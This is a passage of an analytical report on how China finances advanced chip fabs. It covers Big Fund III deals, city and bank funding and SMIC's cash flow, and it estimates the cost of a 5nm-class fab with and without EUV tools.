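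SMIC's purchase of the rest of its Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, shows how a fund can get out of an investment. Cao (2026) reports in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* that SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to the Big Fund and four other investors for their 49% stake. That values all of SMNC at about 83 billion yuan. The fund exchanged an unlisted stake for listed shares and is now SMIC's third-largest shareholder. At SMIC's Shanghai closing price on 12 November 2026, the new shares were worth about 61 billion yuan.

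Other investments by the first two phases went badly. heise describes corruption and bankruptcies worth billions connected with them, and China arrested several senior managers in 2022. The government said it would improve the structure of phase III but gave no details.

### What Big Fund III has bought

The first two phases of the Big Fund put much of their money into fabs. Phase I invested in 23 companies, including SMIC and Hua Hong, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Phase II's largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. Together, the two phases also hold 23% of the memory maker YMTC.

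TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, said in August 2026 that Big Fund III had turned away from funding fab construction. It now invests in packaging and chip-design blocks through Huaxin Dingxin, in equipment and materials through Guotou Jixin, and in AI chips through a third vehicle. Chinese company records show that Huaxin Dingxin has about 93 billion yuan of capital and Guotou Jixin about 71 billion, nearly all of it from Big Fund III. They also show that Big Fund III is the main investor in a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund.

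Nikkei, cited by Shilov, reported that the fund would begin by investing 93 billion yuan in equipment and materials, but ijiwei says Huaxin Dingxin, the vehicle of that size, is for packaging. The difference matters little for fabs, since neither description mentions them.

These are the deals that Chinese media have reported:

| Company | Business | Stake | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiansui Xinyuan | design blocks for car cameras and displays | 31.58% | 300m yuan |
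| Anhui Juhe Microelectronics | chip packaging | 18% | none |
| Tuojing Jianke | equipment for bonding and stacking chips | not given | 450m yuan |
| Shenyang Zhengxin | gas-flow parts for chipmaking tools | not given | none for the fund alone |
| YunSilicon, TsingMicro, Aijieko Xin | AI and networking chips | not given | none |
| Hua Hong's Wuxi Phase III | a fab for specialty chips | 15% | $625.5m (about 4.3bn yuan) |

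The published amounts total about 5 billion yuan. The Big Fund's investment in Shenyang Zhengxin could add up to 1.57 billion. That is the total from all outside investors, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), which does not give the Big Fund's share.

Shenyang Zhengxin also shows why the company registry is a poor guide to spending. Its investors put in 2.17 billion yuan, almost 200 times its registered capital of about 11 million. When investors pay more than the face value of new shares, the company records the excess as a reserve rather than as registered capital.

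| Stage | Amount | Share of 344bn yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Registered capital of Big Fund III | 344bn yuan | 100% |
| Assigned to the two vehicles and the AI fund | about 224bn yuan | 65% |
| Paid in by shareholders | not published | unknown |
| Committed in deals with published amounts | about 5bn yuan | 1.5% |

The true amount spent is certainly higher than the figure in the last row. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that the AI fund has invested in a number of projects. The industry ministry announced the investments on 19 October 2026 but did not name the companies or the sums, as 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) points out. Companies that fear American sanctions also have a reason to avoid publicizing state investment. But even if the fund has spent ten times the published amount, about 85% of its capital remains.

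Some of the spending on equipment could help fabs indirectly, since SMIC has had to wait for supporting tools that it could not have obtained with cash alone. But developing tools is expensive and slow. Shilov compares the 93 billion yuan ($12.7 billion at the time) with ASML's 2023 research budget of $4.3 billion. The Chinese money would therefore pay for about three years of research at ASML alone, and the fund has to divide it among many companies.

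### A new fab in Wuxi

Big Fund III returned to fabs less than a month after TrendForce described its change of direction. On 1 September 2026, Hua Hong announced a third phase at its site in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai. 陈 (2026), in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*, gives the contributions to its registered capital of $4.17 billion:

| Investor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong and its Shanghai subsidiary | $2,127m | 51% |
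| Wuxi city investment company | $834m | 20% |
| Big Fund III, through Huaxin Dingxin | $625.5m | 15% |
| China Development Bank vehicle | $583.8m | 14% |

Big Fund III promised more than five times as much in this deal as in the Tiansui Xinyuan and Tuojing Jianke deals together, and the money came from Huaxin Dingxin, the vehicle that supposedly concentrates on packaging. TrendForce's description fits the number of deals but not the amounts. The fund's managers can evidently still buy into a fab.

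The registry had recorded the new shareholders by 8 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). Registration makes the commitment firmer than an announcement, but it does not show that anyone has paid.

The fab is to produce about 55,000 wafers a month for specialty chips, which Hua Hong says include power management, analog and embedded memory. It will not make advanced processors, but it could indirectly help a fab that does. If SMIC converted older lines to a 5nm-class process, some of the displaced customers could move to Wuxi. But SMIC would have to give up 240,000 to 260,000 mature wafers a month to free enough floor space for the reference case, and the Wuxi fab could take only about a fifth of them.

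### What cities pay for

A Chinese city usually supports a fab by buying a share of the company that owns it. The chipmaker keeps control and runs the fab, a national fund buys another share, and the joint venture borrows the rest of the money. The city gets jobs, suppliers and tax revenue even if its shares pay no dividend for years.

Shanghai has helped pay for SMIC's most advanced lines in this way. In May 2020, SMIC announced that Big Fund II would invest $1.5 billion in SMSC, the Shanghai subsidiary that runs those lines, and that a city fund would invest $750 million. To pay for the expansion, SMIC let its stake in its most valuable fab fall from 50.1% to 38.5%, giving up majority ownership.

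Four other joint projects show a similar pattern, according to the companies' announcements.

| Project | Planned cost | Registered capital | Chipmaker | National funds and banks | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Jingcheng, Beijing | $7.6bn | $5.0bn | 51% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| SMIC Lingang, Shanghai | $8.87bn | $5.5bn | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Hua Hong Wuxi, Phase II | $6.7bn | $4.0bn | 51% | 29% | 20% |
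| Hua Hong Wuxi, Phase III | not given | $4.17bn | 51% | 29% | 20% |

The cities' equity in the four projects totals about $3.8 billion. Where the planned cost is known, shareholders supply about 63% of it and lenders supply the rest, and the city's equity covers about an eighth of the total cost. At that ratio, a city would put roughly $2.5 billion into a $20 billion fab.

Wuxi paid about as much for Huahong's third phase as for the second. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that state-owned companies in the city set up a 6-billion-yuan vehicle for the third phase, after 5.8 billion yuan for the second. The national share was 29% in both phases. Big Fund II provided all of it in the second phase, while Big Fund III provided about half in the third and the China Development Bank vehicle provided the rest.

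Cities can also offer land, finished buildings, cheap loans and discounts on electricity. Contracts for this support are rarely public, but its value can be estimated for a fab the size of the reference case, using the costs in the earlier sections.

| Support | Assumption | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | one eighth of the cost | $2.5bn |
| Ready-built shell | city pays for the building, chipmaker rents it | $4–6bn less to raise at the start |
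| Free land | 42 hectares at $500 per m² | $0.2bn once |
| Cheaper loans | one percentage point off $7.4bn | $74m a year |
| Cheaper electricity | 20% off | about $50m a year |

The equity and the building are worth far more than the other items. A ready-built shell also saves time, because the city can start construction before the chipmaker has raised all its money. But if the chipmaker pays full rent or has to buy the building later, the shell only postpones the cost.

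Local support is harder to add up nationally. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, counted more than 15 local chip funds totaling about $25 billion. This is the best available starting point, but it is based on the funds' announced sizes, and funds can take years to raise their money or fail to raise it. The total also includes money for chip design and packaging, but excludes land, buildings and every fund announced since.

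The Shenzhen government's projects are probably the largest gap. Gao says the city government has supported several chip plants in Guangdong province to try to free Huawei from American sanctions. These plants belong to private companies that publish no accounts. If the plants are large, the local total could be well above $25 billion.

City money is also less dependable than national money. Local governments used to get much of their income from land sales, which have fallen sharply since 2021. A rich city such as Shanghai or Shenzhen can keep funding a fab for several years, but Wuhan's district government could not rescue HSMC.

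### Tax relief and state credit

China's tax rules favour advanced fabs. Under a 2020 policy, a fab with processes of 28nm or below can be exempt from corporate income tax, normally 25%, for ten years if its owner has an operating term of more than 15 years. Chipmakers can also import some equipment duty-free and deduct more than twice their research spending from taxable profit.

SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives an idea of how much tax breaks are worth to the company. SMIC earned $1,065 million before tax in the first half of the year. About $313 million of this came from unusual items, mainly gains on investments, on which it owed $64 million in tax. It owed only about $37 million, or 5%, on the other $752 million. At China's standard 25% rate it would have owed $188 million, so the lower rate saved it about $150 million in six months. Some of that saving may come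 from past losses or from deductions open to any company.

SMIC lists $20 million of government funding, or 0.4% of revenue, among its unusual items for the half-year. Its direct grants probably total more, because Chinese rules exclude grants closely tied to a company's normal business from that list. Tax relief and grants together are likely worth a few hundred million dollars a year, which is small compared with the billions that state funds put into SMIC's subsidiaries.

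Banks matter more. Loans were to cover $2.68 billion, or 40%, of the cost of the second phase of Hua Hong's Wuxi site. In the Shenyang Zhengxin deal, a bank lent 1 billion yuan, about a third of the planned price of 3.07 billion yuan for a Singapore parts maker. SMIC borrows cheaply, as its finance costs of $179 million for the half-year equal about 2.4% a year on the $14.9 billion it owed at the end of September. The true rate may be somewhat higher if SMIC added part of its interest to the cost of buildings under construction.

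Policy banks, which lend to serve government goals rather than mainly for profit, have begun to supply equity as well. The China Development Bank vehicle that bought 14% of the Wuxi fab belongs to a programme that Beijing launched in 2025. The programme has 500 billion yuan for projects across the economy, so the share that fabs will receive can't be inferred from its size. But it allows a fab project to raise more equity without waiting for Big Fund III.

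In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing a package of 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion) in subsidies and other financing for chips, in addition to the existing funds. At the upper end, it would be larger than Big Fund III. Bloomberg reported that the size and recipients were still undecided, so a chipmaker could not yet rely on the money to sign a contract for tools.

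### What SMIC can pay for itself

SMIC made a profit of $685 million on revenue of $9.33 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). It planned to keep capital spending at about $8.1 billion in 2026, almost twelve times that profit. It can spend so much because profit understates the cash it earns. SMIC pays for its machines when it buys them but deducts their cost from profit over several years, as depreciation. In the first half of 2026, depreciation and amortisation reduced its profit by $2.3 billion without using any cash.

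Figures from 凤凰网 show where the cash went in the second and third quarters:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.01bn | $3.19bn |
| Gross margin | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Cash from operations | $2.52bn | $1.18bn |
| Capital spending | $1.84bn | $1.09bn |
| Put into associated companies | $0.96bn | $1.31bn |
| Debt minus cash, end of quarter | $0.16bn | $1.50bn |

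Over the six months, SMIC's operations generated $3.7 billion in cash, which covered its $2.9 billion of capital spending. But SMIC also invested almost $2.3 billion in associated companies, in which it holds stakes without control, so it spent about $1.5 billion more than its operations brought in. Cash from operations halved in the third quarter, largely because customers owed SMIC more and its inventory grew.

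In these two quarters, SMIC spent on plant at an annual rate of $5.9 billion, less than its plan implied. Late tool deliveries may explain the gap, but capital spending also varies a good deal from quarter to quarter.

SMIC did not name the associated companies that received the $2.3 billion. Some of its associates are investment funds. If others are building fabs, some of China's fab construction is missing from SMIC's capital spending figures.

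SMIC is also earning more on each wafer. In August 2026 it told customers to expect "fairer pricing", as James reports. In the third quarter, its average revenue per 200 mm-equivalent wafer was $1,008, about 11% more than a year earlier. It sold 3.03 million of these wafers, so the increase brought in about $300 million that quarter, or $1.2 billion a year at that rate. Part of the increase came from selling a more expensive mix of chips, and not from higher prices. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) describes rising volumes and prices at Hua Hong too.

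The higher revenue may last for some time. SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. However, SMIC expects its gross margin to fall back to 26–28% in the fourth quarter.

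*大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) quotes a forecast by the brokerage Caitong Securities that SMIC's profit will rise from $1.4 billion in 2026 to $2.5 billion in 2028. The three-year total is about $5.9 billion after paying the partners' share. SMIC could add to this by borrowing. At the end of September, its debt minus its cash was only 3.9% of its equity, which implies equity of about $38 billion. If lenders let that ratio rise to 30%, SMIC could borrow roughly another $10 billion.

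SMIC does not publish how much it spends on advanced lines. Its recent fab plans are mostly for 28nm and older processes, which have customers waiting. SMIC therefore cannot spend a large part of its $8.1 billion on 5nm-class chips unless it gives up expansion elsewhere.

### Selling shares

Chinese chipmakers can also raise money by selling new shares, and they don't have to repay it. SMIC's market value was 957 billion yuan at the closing price on 12 November 2026. If it increased its share count by 5%, it could raise about 48 billion yuan ($7 billion), before any discount to attract buyers. That is almost a year of its planned capital spending.

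The amount depends heavily on when the shares are sold. SMIC's Shanghai shares closed at 173 yuan on 9 July, compared with 111.72 yuan in November, so the same sale in July would have raised about 74 billion yuan. The market value also counts every share at the Shanghai price, although the company's Hong Kong shares cost less than half as much.

Smaller companies have been selling shares throughout the year. The AI chip designer Enflame and the Guangzhou chipmaker CanSemi passed their listing reviews on 15 June with plans to raise a combined 13.5 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). Of the two, only CanSemi runs a fab, and it makes analog chips. The optical chip company XPHOR planned to raise another 2.43 billion yuan.

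TrendForce says the memory makers CXMT and YMTC are also turning to the capital markets. The first two Big Funds supported both companies. Their listings may be the most useful ones for advanced logic, because the more they raise from private investors, the less they need from the state funds that also invest in SMIC.

### When the same yuan appears twice

Announcements of chip investment in China often describe the same money at different stages. In Wuxi, for example, the city's investment vehicle has 6 billion yuan ($0.88 billion) and promised $834 million of it to the fab. Big Fund III promised $625.5 million, and the fab's registered capital is $4.17 billion. Adding all four figures would give $6.5 billion, but the fab's shareholders have promised $4.17 billion in total.

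National totals can also count the same money twice. Shanghai's 30 billion yuan is part of Big Fund III's 344 billion, so an estimate that adds local money to the Big Fund must count that sum, and the contributions from Beijing and Shenzhen, only once. The capital of Huaxin Dingxin and Guotou Jixin is also Big Fund money. The state banks both own shares in the fund and lend to the fabs, but their investments and loans are separate money.

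SMIC's capital spending overlaps with the funds' figures because it includes spending by its jointly owned subsidiaries, which get part of their capital from partners. If a city fund invests $500 million in one of these subsidiaries and the subsidiary spends it on etchers, both the city's announcement and SMIC's capital spending include that $500 million.

Some transactions bring in no new money. In August 2026, SMIC's main holding company increased its registered capital from $6.53 billion to $7.53 billion, according to 东方财富网's *中芯国际控股增资至75.3亿美元* (2026). SMIC owns that company outright, so it was moving money within the group. The 40.6 billion yuan in shares that SMIC issued for SMNC also bought no new tools, because the deal only changed who owned a fab that was already running.

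## The total bill compared with the money available

A fab that starts 100,000 5nm-class wafers a month would cost about $26 billion to build without EUV, or $20 billion with it. Running it would cost about $3.2 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion. China can raise the money for one fab like this. Adding the 500,000 wafers a month of capacity that it reportedly wants by 2030 would cost about $130 billion, which is more than its known chip funds and its largest chipmaker could pay together.

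### The bill

The central case for the fab with EUV scales up TSMC's 2018 plan for the first three phases of Fab 18. The low case assumes that the same spending bought more capacity. Patel and Ahmad put TSMC's total 5nm capacity in 2022 at well over 120,000 wafers a month. If the three phases supplied 120,000 of those, capacity for 100,000 wafers a month would cost about $14 billion. The high case adds 40% to the central case, because TSMC later invested that much more per phase. It also adds 40% to the cost of the extra non-scanner tools, which raises the high estimate for all extra tools from $9 billion to $12 billion.

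| $ billion | Low, with EUV | Low, without | Central, with EUV | Central, without | High, with EUV | High, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production tools | 11.2 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| Building, including air, water and power systems | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| **Cost to build** | **14.0** | **16.0** | **20.0** | **26.0** | **28.0** | **43.5** |
| Electricity and water, per year | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
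| Staff, per year | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Materials, parts and maintenance, per year | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.84 |
| **Cost to run, per year** | **2.5** | **3.0** | **2.5** | **3.2** | **2.8** | **4.0** |

The extra cost of lacking EUV is the difference between the two columns in each case, which is $2 billion, $6 billion or $15.5 billion in capital and about $0.5 billion, $0.7 billion or $1.2 billion a year in running costs. In the central case, over three quarters of the $26 billion would be needed even if ASML could sell EUV scanners to China.

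Materials and maintenance are the least certain running cost. SMIC (2026) reported $1,320 million of manufacturing costs other than depreciation in the second quarter, when it shipped 2.87 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers. That is about $1,035 per 300 mm wafer. If SMIC's wafers average 40 patterning passes and the cost rises in proportion to the number of passes, a wafer with 81 passes costs about $2,100. Subtracting staff and utility costs leaves $2 billion a year for materials and maintenance across the whole fab.

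The central case raises this by 30%, assuming that half of it goes on patterning and that the patterning half rises by 60%. The high case raises all of it by 42%. The low case uses Applied Materials' estimate of $70 per wafer for one litho-etch loop. Depreciating the loop's tools over five years would account for $58 of that and electricity for $2, leaving about $10 for everything else. At $10 each, 34 more loops would add $340 per wafer, or $0.4 billion a year. None of the cases subtracts the cost of maintaining EUV scanners, so all three may overstate the penalty somewhat.

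### Checks against Fab 18 and SMIC's own projects

TSMC put the cost of all eight phases of Fab 18 at about $60 billion without giving their total capacity. Patel and Ahmad estimated from TSMC's plans for Arizona that a 3nm fab costs 38% to 55% more per monthly wafer start than a 5nm one. Fab 18's first three phases, for 5nm chips, cost about $204,000 per monthly start, so the later phases, for 3nm chips, would cost $282,000 to $316,000.

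At that price, the remaining $43 billion would pay for 136,000 to 153,000 wafers a month, or 27,000 to 31,000 per phase. The first three phases average 28,000, so TSMC's two investment figures are consistent with each other. All eight phases average $254,000 to $274,000 per monthly wafer start. The reference case without EUV costs $260,000, so a Chinese chipmaker would pay about as much for 5nm-class capacity as TSMC paid on average for a mixture of 5nm and 3nm.

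The range in SMIC's own announcements is wider. The figures below come from Ding (2020) for Beijing, AnandTech for Lingang, Evertiq for Tianjin and Yicai Global's *SMIC to Build USD2.4 Billion Chip Plant With Shenzhen's Gov't* for Shenzhen. SMIC gave figures for an older joint venture in Beijing, and Wccftech's *SMIC To Set Up $12 Billion Plant In Shanghai, China* covers SN1, SMIC's first fab for advanced chips.

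| Project | Process | Planned cost | Wafers a month | Cost per monthly start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 28nm and above | $2.4bn | 40,000 | $60,000 |
| Xiqing, Tianjin | 28nm to 180nm | $7.5bn | 100,000 | $75,000 |
| Jingcheng, Beijing | 28nm and above | $7.6bn | 100,000 | $76,000 |
| Lingang, Shanghai | 28nm and above | $8.87bn | 100,000 | $89,000 |
| Older Beijing venture | 45nm and finer | $3.59bn | 35,000 | $103,000 |
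| SN1, Shanghai | below 14nm | $12bn | 35,000 | $343,000 |
| Reference case with EUV | 5nm-class | $20bn | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| Reference case without EUV | 5nm-class | $26bn | 100,000 | $260,000 |

Comparing these projects with a 5nm-class fab requires adjusting their costs for the number of masks. A 28nm process takes about 44 masks, judging by the size of TSMC's older fabs, so the three 100,000-wafer projects cost $1,700 to $2,000 per mask for each monthly start. At that rate, a 5nm-class fab with the same capacity and 115 masks would cost $20 billion to $23 billion, a little below the central estimate.

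SN1's budget suggests a much higher bill. If SMIC budgeted for a 7nm-class process with about 87 masks, the fab costs $3,900 per mask, and the reference case would cost $45 billion, close to the high case. If SMIC budgeted for a 14nm-class process with fewer than 60 masks, the same calculation gives almost $70 billion.

Small fabs cost more per wafer, and SMIC may have bought SN1's tools with later processes in mind. Announced totals also differ in what they include. According to Patel and Ahmad, the $12 billion that TSMC first announced for 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona includes all spending from 2021 to 2029, while its figure for Fab 18 covers only the initial construction and equipment. SN1's total might also include spending in later years. Still, it is SMIC's only published budget for an advanced fab, and it suggests that the actual cost is more likely to be above the $26 billion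 than below it.

SMIC has also recently spent more per unit of added capacity than it planned to spend on mature fabs. It spent $4.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its capacity grew by the equivalent of about 25,700 300 mm wafers a month. That is $175,000 for each wafer of added monthly capacity, about twice what it planned to pay at Lingang. Some of the money probably went on advanced lines, and some on tools that have yet to start production.

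### What moves the result most

The bill is $26 billion when every input is at its central value. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. Yield affects the number of wafers needed, which equals planned wafers × planned yield ÷ actual yield.

| Input | Favourable or mild change | Unfavourable change | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, if the plan assumes 60% | falls to 50% | falls to 20% | $31bn to $78bn |
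| Cost of the underlying EUV fab | 120,000 wafers from Fab 18's first three phases | everything but scanners costs 40% more | $18bn to $36bn |
| Chinese machines for half of the non-scanner tools | half the foreign price | same price as foreign | $25bn to $30bn |
| Immersion passes per EUV pass | 3 | 5 | $24bn to $29bn |
| Throughput of all tools | 10% higher | 10% lower | $24bn to $29bn |
| Share of other tools used for patterning | one third | two thirds | $24bn to $28bn |

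The penalty is $4 billion if three immersion passes replace each EUV pass, and $9 billion if five do. The total bill changes proportionally less, because most of it is for steps that stay the same.

The row for Chinese tools assumes that each one finishes 71% as many wafers as its foreign equivalent. At half the foreign price, these tools save the fab money even though it needs more of them. A fab with EUV scanners would pay most of the same penalty for using slow Chinese etchers, so the penalty results mainly from export controls in general rather than from the lack of EUV.

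Slow scanners raise the total bill moderately. If every immersion scanner ran at the 165 wafers an hour that SemiAnalysis assumed for SMIC, the fab would need about 80 instead of 53, which would add $2.4 billion.

### Cost per wafer

TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) gives five to seven years as the standard period for depreciating chip tools. The table below uses five years for tools, an assumed 20 years for buildings, and 1.2 million wafers a year.

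| Per wafer | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, with EUV | $1,980 | $2,830 | $3,970 |
| Depreciation, without | $2,190 | $3,580 | $6,110 |
| Running cost, with EUV | $2,080 | $2,080 | $2,320 |
| Running cost, without | $2,460 | $2,690 | $3,290 |
| **Total, with EUV** | **$4,060** | **$4,910** | **$6,290** |
| **Total, without** | **$4,650** | **$6,270** | **$9,400** |
| Increase | 15% | 28% | 49% |

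These totals leave out research, interest and faulty chips. Depreciation makes up 57% of the central total without EUV, which fits TrendForce's statement that depreciation often exceeds half of a fab's production costs. Depreciating the tools over seven years instead would lower that total to about $5,300 but leave the increase at 28%. Patel and colleagues earlier estimated that processing costs would rise by about 20%, which falls between the low and central cases.

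Reports of SMIC's actual prices are older and suggest a larger gap. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC was charging 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5nm and 7nm products. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a claim that SMIC's 5nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's. The later report may only repeat the earlier one, since both also put SMIC's yield at about a third of TSMC's.

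A 50% premium matches the high case, but it is a difference in price, and TSMC has a gross margin above 50%. If SMIC earned its recent margin of about 30% on these wafers, each would cost about twice as much to make as TSMC's. The lack of EUV explains only part of such a gap. Low volumes, less productive tools and inexperience probably explain much of the rest.

Longport's *Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* forecasts that SMIC's depreciation will reach nearly $5 billion in 2026 and peak in 2027. The reference fab would add another $4.3 billion a year. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $2,270 per 300 mm wafer, and it would have to charge almost three times that for the new fab's wafers just to cover their cost.

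### One fab against the available money

Big Fund III has about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) that it has not yet assigned and could invest directly in fabs. Huaxin Dingxin, the vehicle that bought into Hua Hong's new fab in Wuxi, has another 93 billion yuan.

| Source of money | Amount | Whole fab ($26bn) as a share | EUV penalty ($6bn) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund III, all of it | $51bn | 51% | 12% |
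| Big Fund III, unassigned part | $18bn | 148% | 34% |
| Unassigned part and Huaxin Dingxin | $31bn | 83% | 19% |
| Local chip funds announced by 2021 | $25bn | 104% | 24% |
| SMIC's planned capital spending, 2026 | $8.1bn | 321% | 74% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some amounts twice. Less than $18 billion may now be unassigned, because Big Fund III has joined a large investment in SMIC's advanced lines.

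That investment went into SMSC, also called SMIC South, which Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies as the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7nm process. SMIC announced in December 2025 that shareholders would put in $7.78 billion, which TrendForce says is for developing technology and expanding capacity at 14nm and below. This is more than the central estimate of the whole EUV penalty.

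Accounts of who is paying differ. TrendForce names Big Fund III and six state banks, while Trivium China names SMIC, the Big Fund and several Shanghai funds. Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025) lists all three phases of the Big Fund among the parties. The banks own part of Big Fund III, which may explain the difference. None of the three sources gives Big Fund III's share, so that share is not included in the roughly 5 billion yuan the fund has committed in deals with published amounts. A share of one tenth of the total would be enough to double that figure.

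No single source would have to pay for the whole fab. The next table splits the cost between shareholders and lenders as in SMIC's and Hua Hong's earlier projects, then splits the shareholders' part among them as in Wuxi.

| | Share of cost | One fab | Five fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's equity | 32% | $8.4bn | $42bn |
| National funds' and banks' equity | 18% | $4.8bn | $24bn |
| City's equity | 13% | $3.3bn | $16bn |
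| Loans | 37% | $9.6bn | $48bn |
| **Total, rounded** | | **$26bn** | **$130bn** |

For one fab built over three years, SMIC would pay $2.8 billion a year, about a third of its capital spending. National investors would contribute 32 billion yuan, 9% of Big Fund III. In the high case of $43.5 billion, they would contribute only $8 billion, but SMIC would have to find $4.7 billion a year. Shanghai or Beijing could probably afford the city's share, but a smaller city might struggle.

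One fab is still a very large project for SMIC. All the company's land, buildings and equipment had a book value of $33.1 billion after depreciation in June 2026. The reference fab would cost almost 80% of that.

### The further 500,000 wafers

Meeting the reported goal for 2030 would take five more fabs of this size, which would cost $130 billion in the central case, $80 billion in the low case and $218 billion in the high case. About $30 billion of the central figure is the extra cost of lacking EUV. Repeating designs could make the later fabs cheaper, but building several at once would raise the cost of tools and experienced staff.

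To finish by 2030, the chipmakers would have to spend about $32 billion a year for four years, which is four times SMIC's current annual capital spending. Their own share of that would be more than $10 billion a year. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked companies could cover part of this, but SMIC has by far the largest known budget.

National investors would have to provide $24 billion, or about 160 billion yuan. That is less than half of Big Fund III's registered capital but more than the part not yet assigned. If shareholders paid in the capital evenly over ten years, the fund would receive only about $20 billion in four years, so it could not provide the full $24 billion in that time even if it made no other investments.

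The package of 200 billion to 500 billion yuan that officials reportedly discussed in December 2025 would cover between a fifth and just over half of the $130 billion. The government could also sell bonds or tell state banks to lend more. The loans in the table come to $48 billion, more than three times SMIC's debt at the end of September, and would cost about $1.2 billion a year in interest at the rate SMIC pays now.

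Customers would have to pay for the output too. Six million wafers a year at $6,270 each cost about $38 billion, nearly three times SMIC's annualized third-quarter revenue. If customers paid less, the state would have to cover the difference every year, and the Big Fund, which buys shares, was not set up to do that.

### The case that the state can pay

An advanced fab in China does not have to earn a commercial return. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the government's electronics manufacturing plan to 2030 makes breakthroughs across the whole chip industry its top priority for basic industrial strength. State shareholders have also kept paying for SMIC's advanced lines. SMSC's registered capital rose from $210 million to $3.5 billion in 2018 and then to $6.5 billion (SMIC, 2020). Including the December 2025 investment,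 shareholders have promised about $14 billion, over half the cost of the reference fab.

Outside shareholders paid $1.8 billion in cash into SMIC's subsidiaries in the first half of 2026, according to SMIC's accounts. New investors are also joining. Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that the insurer China Life is forming a chip fund of about $737 million as Beijing calls for "patient" capital.

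Customers have few alternatives. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei (republished by KrASIA) that all the country's designers had turned to domestic manufacturers. Two people told Nikkei that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and Huawei gets the most. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate limit than the ability to design AI chips. Chinese customers now provide 90.8% of SMIC's revenue, up from 86.2% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网.

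These customers would pay little more per chip. Without EUV, the central estimate of a wafer's cost rises by $1,360. Ahmad and Wagner measured Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro at about 140 mm², so roughly 450 would fit on a wafer. This adds about $3 per chip, or $6 if half of them fail, which hardly affects the price of a flagship phone. The added cost would be proportionally larger for an AI processor several times the size, but its buyers have even fewer foreign alternatives.

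However, SMIC cares somewhat about profit, because it has outside shareholders and regularly sells new shares. TrendForce describes SMIC's purchase of the remaining 49% of SMNC as a way to balance short-term earnings pressure with long-term investment. SMNC had already written off much of its equipment, and TrendForce expected it to earn more than 3 billion to 4 billion yuan a year. The added stake would bring SMIC about $215 million to $290 million a year. The annual penalty in the reference case is $1.6 billion, including depreciation, so the older fabs could cover only a fraction of it.

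This argument works for one fab, because the annual penalty is small enough for customers, taxpayers or SMIC's shareholders to absorb. It is weaker for five more fabs, which would need new public money on a scale the government has discussed but not announced.

### The case that something else runs out first

SMIC had $13.4 billion in cash and deposits at the end of September 2026 but had spent only $4.5 billion of a planned $8.1 billion on plant and equipment. To meet the plan, it would need to spend $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than three times as much as in the third. A chipmaker short of money would not normally hold that much cash while spending below its plan.

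SMIC's struggle to buy supporting equipment is a likelier explanation. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign tool suppliers told Nikkei that rapid expansion would remain difficult under so many equipment restrictions.

The gap in spending is weaker evidence than it looks because SMIC also put $2.3 billion into unnamed associated companies. If all of that money went into fabs, SMIC's total investment over nine months would be $6.8 billion, slightly ahead of the pace its plan required. Much of SMIC's cash is also borrowed.

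Competing projects also take part of the money. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 300 mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2026, and Tom's Hardware thinks much of this will be for older processes. Big Fund III also spreads its money widely, and will probably continue to because the five-year plan covers the whole industry. But fabs for older processes bring in customers and cash, so giving them up would free less money than is budgeted for them.

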